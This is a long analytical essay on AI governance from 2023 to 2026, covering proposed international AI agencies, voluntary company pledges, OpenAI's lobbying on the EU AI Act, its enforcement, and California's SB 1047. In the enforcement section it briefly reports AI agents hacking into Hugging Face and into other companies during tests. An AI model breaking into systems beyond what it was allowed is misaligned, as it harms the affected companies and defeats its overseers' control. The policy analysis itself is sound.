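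Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, made two quite different proposals within two months. In September 2023, while running the start-up Inflection AI, he argued that governments should license powerful AI systems to ensure humanity's survival, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). In October, he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for an expert panel in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They wrote that national measures could only go so far with an inherently global technology, and they wanted an objective body to help shape protocols and norms, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*.

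A week later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), set out a fuller version. Schmidt and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it. The panel would have informed policymakers and the public about AI safety, but it would have had no power to inspect or stop a company. It could still have been useful, since governments can hardly regulate risks that they don't understand, and Suleyman may have seen it as a step towards licences. Schmidt told a forum in Washington that the panel would "feed accurate information to policymakers". CEI, a free-market think tank, replied with a statement, *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, that called the idea a "historic mistake".

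Microsoft instead proposed strong national rules in its blueprint, *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI's post. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted a new US agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, would need "safety brakes" so that people could shut them down. Such an agency could refuse a licence, which neither the IAEA nor an expert panel can do. The proposal might also have suited Microsoft, one of the few companies that could easily supply the licensed data centres every developer of powerful models would need.

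### What the DeepMind paper added

The most detailed proposal of 2023 came in a paper by Ho and colleagues. Three of the eleven researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and the others included academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper isn't company policy, but it shows what people inside the companies thought an agency would involve.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" described four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would work like the IPCC. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and "possibly" monitor whether they did. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers, much as CERN does for physics.

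Ho and colleagues listed problems with each proposal. A commission would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to review, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. A collaborative would have to share powerful technology without spreading dangerous versions of it. A safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most needed safety research, and might not get proper access to those models.

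The mildest form of monitoring would have countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. A stricter body would check whether countries had adopted good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Inspections of large data centres, roughly comparable to IAEA safeguards, would be stricter still. The paper predicted that countries would find it harder to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Some would fear that others were cheating, and some that inspectors would obtain state secrets.

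They put more thought than OpenAI's leaders did into why any country would join. Members might get access to advanced AI or to computing power, which only a few countries supply. Or they might refuse to import AI from countries without the organisation's certificate, just as states can bar foreign airlines from their airspace when safety oversight at home is poor. Members could enforce the rules by restricting imports, so the organisation wouldn't need police of its own. A smaller club of like-minded countries could start sooner, but it might then be harder to bring in the others, and a club without China would leave out one of the most important countries.

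Ho and colleagues also doubted that countries would regulate AI properly on their own, because AI brings large geopolitical benefits and opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Their case for an international body therefore supports the race argument, and it doesn't depend on any company's wish to avoid domestic law.

The bodies that these people proposed in 2023 would have had very different powers.

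| Proposal | Could it inspect or test? | Could it keep a model off the market? | Who would enforce its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international authority | Yes | Partly, by restricting deployment | Not stated |
| Altman's US licensing agency | Yes, with outside audits | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | The US government |
| Microsoft's licensing agency | Yes | Yes, by refusing a licence | The US government |
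| Last stage of Hassabis's sequence | Yes, through audits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Suleyman and Schmidt's panel | No | No | Nobody, since it would only advise |
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Possibly | Possibly, by withholding a certificate | Member states, through trade and access to technology |

The national agencies were the strongest. The international ones either could not block anything or had a power that nobody had worked out how to enforce.

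### Pledges in Washington

On 21 July 2023, two months after the Senate hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated content.

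Most of the pledges applied only to future models more powerful than the best ones already on the market, which was roughly the threshold OpenAI's leaders had wanted. A company that broke its pledge faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

Some of the companies had publicly asked for more than a voluntary deal. Altman and Smith had both endorsed licensing in May, and the commitments were written to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. President Biden could not pass a law without Congress, but his administration could get a pledge quickly. In October, it made one part of the pledge mandatory through an executive order that Trump later revoked.

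In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley also published a stronger proposal, a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models. It was fairly close to what Altman had told them he wanted, and Smith welcomed it when he testified a few days later, but Congress never passed it. The companies' public record is consistent with having wanted the law, but also with supporting a bill that had little chance of passing.

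### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they should work together on it, but they accepted no binding obligations. The voluntary approach suited the host, since Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said a week earlier that Britain would "not rush to regulate".

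At the same summit, several governments and developers, though not China, agreed that governments should test new models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has relied on that understanding since.

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all the main American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

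On paper this went further than anything OpenAI's leaders had proposed a year before, because it included a promise not to build. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting one it never expected to reach. Each company also assessed its own models and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough. It was supposed to take advice from outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, but was free to ignore it.

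Both governments and companies had a part in making the pledge voluntary. The British and South Korean governments brokered the text and didn't offer a law in its place. The idea came from the companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Hassabis had told Patel that DeepMind already had similar rules inside its safety councils and would start to publish them, which it did a few days before the Seoul summit. Every signatory therefore pledged to do what the three leading developers were already doing.

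Governments at Seoul also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, which might have replaced the companies' own. The Paris summit didn't produce any shared thresholds.

### The United Nations says not yet

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, although only member states could create one. That autumn he appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to consider the options. Its 39 members came from governments, universities, civil society and companies, and included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. James Manyika of Google was a co-chair.

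In its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage. It said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, countries might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. In the meantime it proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries and a small UN office.

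It is unclear whether the companies persuaded the UN committee not to recommend an IAEA for AI. Company executives were a small minority of its members, who served in a personal capacity, though one came from the company that had proposed such an agency. There are other good explanations, including that the US and China would have had to accept inspection, which neither was offering to do. Ho and colleagues had warned more than a year earlier how hard that would be.

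In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel to inform governments without telling them what to do. No other existing body comes as close to the international bodies that company leaders called for in 2023. It resembles the panel that Suleyman, Schmidt and Amodei had asked for, which would have had no power over developers.

### How the pledges have fared

The five main developers all published a framework by the Paris deadline, though Meta and Microsoft did so only in the last days before the summit. Elon Musk's xAI, another Seoul signatory, had only a draft by then and finished it later that year. Some other signatories published nothing in time.

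Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. No body existed to settle the dispute, and Google faced no penalty.

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The same revision dropped persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks, leaving it to OpenAI's usage rules. In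 the Senate two years earlier, Altman's first example of a model that should need a licence was one that could persuade or manipulate people.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors were doing. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy drops that promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it would consider delaying a model mainly when it is ahead of its rivals. It also promised more disclosure, with regular reports on the risks of its models and some outside review. The company argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

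OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for rewriting their promises, as the simple race model would predict, since the Seoul commitments did not make rivals keep theirs. This supports the developers who said in 2023 that they needed binding rules for everyone. But the two companies had written their own promises knowing they had competitors, and each was free to rewrite them because they were not legally binding. The UK and South Korea, which had announced the Seoul pledge, had no legal means of holding Anthropic to the version it gave up.

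## The EU AI Act: lobbying from 2022 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Altman asked the Senate for licences in May 2023. The European Parliament voted on it the month after his request. The Act was the first general AI law that the frontier developers faced, and it would be binding. OpenAI had been lobbying on it since June 2022, almost a year before its leaders proposed an international agency.

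### Duties and bans

EU lawmakers sorted AI systems by how much harm they could do and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems meant for one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and policing. The company that puts such a system on the market, its legal "provider", must manage its risks, keep records of what the system does and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling it, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements.

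Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

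Article 5 lists the practices the Act prohibits. The Commission originally proposed to ban practices such as social scoring by public authorities and manipulating people with subliminal techniques, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). When the Act became law in 2024, the list had eight entries, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils.

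A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.4 billion for breaking a ban and €600 million for breaching the other rules.

None of the eight bans stops a company from training a model, however capable, so frontier developers had much more reason to care about who would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

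### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's early lobbying in Brussels comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation. Perrigo obtained the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI through freedom of information requests.

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared overregulation. The source added that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

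In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper with suggestions for the AI Act. This was two months before the release of ChatGPT, when the company's main products were the language model GPT-3, the image generator Dall-E 2 and the coding tool Codex.

"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI said it already policed those uses. For example, it wouldn't let a customer use GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might let GPT-3 suggest wording for a job advert that a person would review. Customers reached the model through OpenAI's servers, so the company could vet them and cut off anyone who abused it.

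One of OpenAI's four main requests concerned a draft from the French government, which chaired the Council of member governments in the first half of 2022. The draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems from the duties for high-risk systems if they told users not to put their systems to high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not studying misuse, since a company that found reasons to expect it would lose the exemption. OpenAI wanted to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

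The objection seems fair, since a safety law shouldn't penalise companies for testing their own products. But under OpenAI's wording, a provider would have avoided the high-risk duties by assessing itself and taking steps that it, at least at first, judged reasonable.

A proposal in Parliament would also have made a system high-risk if it generated text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". GPT-3 could produce such text on almost any subject. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop the clause and rely instead on the Act's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, which it said they could strengthen if necessary.

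A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to repeat the conformity assessment. OpenAI also wanted an exception for changes that make a system safer. Its example was hate speech, where new slurs appear too quickly for formal assessments to keep up. Under its proposal, a provider that later had reason to think such a change had harmed people would have to reverse it and get a new assessment before trying again.

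OpenAI's last request in the white paper was to narrow the high-risk categories for hiring and education. It agreed that systems should count as high-risk if they make hiring decisions or if employers rely on them as a main input to those decisions. It didn't think tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit should count. The company also supported a faster procedure for adding new high-risk uses to the list, so not all of its proposals would have loosened the law.

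### Who should carry the duties

OpenAI mainly argued that risk depends on how a model is used. Suppose that 1,000 businesses build products on one model, and 50 of them use it to screen job applicants. If the law classes the model as high-risk, its developer must meet the hiring standards even for the 950 businesses that don't use it for hiring. The developer also can't know how each of the 50 will use the model, what data they will give it or whether anyone will check the results.

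However, if the law treats only the use as high-risk, 50 mostly smaller businesses must each assess a model that they can't look inside. Only the developer knows what went into the training data, and only the developer can correct a flaw in the model itself. A sensible law would probably put some duties on both the developer and the businesses, which is roughly what the EU did.

Perrigo reports that Google and Microsoft, like OpenAI, had lobbied to put the strictest duties on businesses that apply AI to high-risk uses. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which gave it another reason to support OpenAI's position.

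### Which requests succeeded

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its version of the Act. Parliament still had to negotiate with the member governments, and the law took another year, although Perrigo calls this version the final text. The table compares OpenAI's requests with the result.

| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Parliament left out earlier wording to that effect. The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models |
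| Drop the clause on realistic AI-generated text and video | Parliament left it out. The final Act relies on labelling |
| Exempt safety updates from new conformity assessments | They didn't adopt a general exemption. The final Act spares some changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment |
| Limit the hiring and education categories to systems that affect decisions | They added an exemption for systems with no material influence on decisions |

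"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo about the clause on realistic content. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another rights group, said the hiring exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The law matches OpenAI's requests fairly well, but that doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft wanted much the same on general-purpose systems and had been lobbying in Brussels for longer. Some of the ideas, such as not regulating a tool that drafts exam questions, were also sensible enough that lawmakers might have reached them without help.

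Parliament's version also put duties directly on the providers of "foundation models", large models that others build on. They would have to prevent their models from generating illegal content, disclose copyrighted training material and assess risks. OpenAI had not requested these duties in 2022, but a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. In the negotiations that followed, France and Germany tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect national firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

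### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI saw no conflict between its lobbying and its public calls for regulation. A company spokesperson said that EU policymakers had asked for OpenAI's views in 2022, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools.

The dates help OpenAI's case, since Altman asked for licences eight months after the white paper, and only for models above a threshold far above GPT-3. A company can consistently think that a 2020 language model needs no special regulation and that a future superintelligence does. OpenAI also wrote in the white paper that making AI safe would require oversight "beyond industry alone".

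The defence is weaker on what OpenAI left out. Its white paper did not propose licences, outside audits or mandatory tests before a model's release, all of which Altman later recommended to senators. The records that Perrigo describes do not show OpenAI raising these ideas in Brussels afterwards either. On 31 March 2023, six weeks before Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI staff met Commission officials, demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and explained the value of "learning by operating", the company's phrase for releasing models and adjusting them as people use them.

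Leufer thought OpenAI was telling officials "trust us to self-regulate", boasting about its safety measures but refusing when anyone suggested making them the legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI did offer in its white paper to make misuse assessments a condition of the exemption it wanted. But only companies that wanted the exemption would have had to do the assessments, and OpenAI proposed no outside check on the assessments.

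### "Cease operating"

Altman told reporters in London on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly accused the company of attempting blackmail.

Altman withdrew the remark on 26 May, after meeting several European leaders. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* quotes his tweet that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

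Altman's remark about leaving the EU wasn't improper in itself, since a company that can't obey a law has to leave or change its product. He quickly backed away from it, which suggests that OpenAI had no real plan to go. But he made the remark three weeks before Parliament's vote, when lawmakers could still soften the text. A threat to leave also encourages the kind of competition between governments that Askell and colleagues had warned about.

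### Did anyone lobby against the bans?

OpenAI's white paper doesn't mention the prohibitions in Article 5. The company said it was limiting itself to issues on which it had particular experience, so it may have agreed with the bans or simply not expected them to affect it. Perrigo's account of Google's and Microsoft's lobbying covers only the high-risk duties. The documents show developers trying to narrow their duties, but don't show whether any developer tried to remove a ban.

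This does not amount to support for red lines, because most of the bans concern what employers, police forces and public authorities do with AI. A developer of general-purpose models could accept them with little effect on its own business. The developers might have reacted differently to a ban on models that can copy themselves, or on training runs above a certain size. Altman told senators that federal law should forbid some capabilities, but OpenAI did not propose any such ban in the white paper.

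### Meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests in 2023. Of these, 84 (about 87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes.

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, added up the lobbying spending that digital companies and their associations declare in the EU's register. The total had risen by about a third since 2023, from €113 million a year to €151 million. Meta declared the most, at €10 million.

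The companies report these figures themselves, and the totals cover all of the digital industry's lobbying, including on privacy, competition and online content, so they can't show what any developer spent on the AI Act. The count of meetings is more relevant, but it includes companies that only use AI and doesn't record what anyone asked for. Because the Act would apply to many companies, some imbalance in the meetings would be normal even if officials listened to everyone equally.

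### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how a company could meet them. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

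Almost every chapter caused arguments. Developers objected that the copyright measures went beyond EU law, while publishers and musicians thought them too weak. Developers also disliked having to let outsiders test their models. The final version requires signatories to use outside evaluators for their most advanced models, with some exceptions, such as when a similar model has already proved safe. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when a March 2025 draft made it optional to assess some risks, including discrimination.

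Google and Meta were the most openly critical of the draft code. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called it a step in the wrong direction, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign it as it stood. The Trump administration also wrote to the Commission that spring to oppose the code.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all eventually signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI proposed that California accept a signature on the code as compliance with state rules.

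Meta refused to sign the code. Kaplan wrote that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, which covers catastrophic risks, and rejected those on documentation and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. The safety chapter may have required less change, because companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish similar frameworks, while the copyright chapter affects what a company can train on.

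Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission warned that companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny, Euronews (2025) reported. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only formal technical standards, not the code, create a legal presumption that a company is complying, and that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models. The code is therefore mainly a convenient way for developers to satisfy a regulator, and refusing to sign it isn't the same as refusing to be regulated.

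### The campaign to delay the Act

By the summer of 2025 companies were lobbying less about the wording of the Act and more about when it would apply. In June CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked EU leaders to pause the Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that there would be no pause.

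Four months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay to the high-risk rules. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

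| Part of the Act | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
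| Two new bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reason for the delay, correctly stating that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. Without finished standards, companies can't easily prove that they meet the requirements.

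Companies also had some influence over the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing them came from companies or consultancies. That doesn't show that anyone delayed the work on purpose, and such committees are often late.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time.

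The frontier developers gained less from the Omnibus than the campaign's size might suggest. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, even though the European executives and CCIA Europe had wanted a wider pause. The delay to the high-risk duties mostly helps companies that sell products such as hiring software and medical devices. Developers benefit indirectly, because some of those companies are their customers, and directly if they sell high-risk products themselves. The delay was worth less to them because they had argued in 2022 and 2023 that the high-risk duties shouldn't fall on their models, and had largely won.

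The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more power over AI developers. The office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. Developers might prefer this to dealing with 27 national authorities. But according to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At the maximum rate, the fines would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

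### New bans that reach the developers

The Omnibus also amended Article 5 to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers acted after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made many sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

These bans affect frontier developers more directly than most of the original eight. They cover systems meant to produce such images, usually called "nudifiers", and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if its provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A general-purpose image generator with poor safeguards could therefore be illegal to sell in the EU. Examples of suitable measures in the regulation include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering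 its output.

For these general-purpose systems, the ban works much like a safety duty with a higher fine. The developer may build the capability and sell the product as long as its safeguards are good enough, and the AI Office or a national authority decides whether they are. Lawmakers could write similar rules for other dangerous capabilities, for example by banning models that will help users make a biological weapon unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The frontier developers already say that they have such safeguards, so their reaction to such a proposal would help show whether they would accept a legal requirement to have them.

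### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask frontier developers to cooperate. Earlier that year OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model so it could study cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use its Claude Mythos model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

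Those powers started on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office can therefore do some of what Altman wanted a US licensing agency to do. The main difference is that a developer doesn't need the Office's permission before releasing a model.

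In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission was in talks with both developers the next day, according to the Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai.

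The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to general-purpose model providers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected providers to have their documents ready, and to have signed the code of practice or found another way to meet its requirements. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions.

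The office is small for the job. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, depending on the 2027 budget. National authorities, which will enforce much of the rest of the Act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be.

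The Commission may also hesitate to fine American companies. When it fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission before August asking it to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

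By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But it wasn't clear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that providers of the most advanced models must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If that argument fails, the EU can recall a model on sale in Europe but may have no power over a more dangerous one that its developer is still testing.

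## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The bill's requirements would have applied before training began, and would have bound OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in their home state. California's legislature passed it two years before the EU could enforce its rules on frontier models, but the governor vetoed it.

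### Which models and which harms

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

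The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, a run would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to cost more than $100 million, and models just above 10^26 would not be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would only have risen with inflation. The bill would therefore probably have exempted larger and larger runs as computing got cheaper, even though better training methods were a reason to lower the threshold.

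As far as outsiders could estimate, no model on sale in August 2024 had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the bill would have applied first to the next generation of models.

The bill's safety duties concerned "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

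### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request. The protocol resembled the frameworks that 16 companies had promised at Seoul that May, but the bill would have required developers to follow their protocols as written.

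After building the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer made this judgement itself and did not need a licence.

From 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. It would also have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a release, and the company to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

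The bill would have let employees report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law, and barred the employer from punishing them for it. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million or $30 million, which is small next to the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be much larger, and a court order to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

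### What Anthropic asked for

The bill had been stricter a month earlier. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it didn't support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed.

Anthropic objected most to "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred if it thought a company's protocol was inadequate. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its own executives had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols, and the state to act before harm only if a company had no protocol, didn't follow it, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe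 happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the company would share the liability.

This kind of deterrence is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $20 billion would bear at most a fifth of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal would also have written roughly its existing practice into law, which is what a company trying to burden its competitors would want. But Anthropic also offered to accept liability for harm its customers caused with its models, which many companies would have fought.

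Legislators accepted several of its requests:

- They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator that would have written safety guidance.
- They limited the financial penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat.
- They made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.
- They deleted a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, along with references to perjury.

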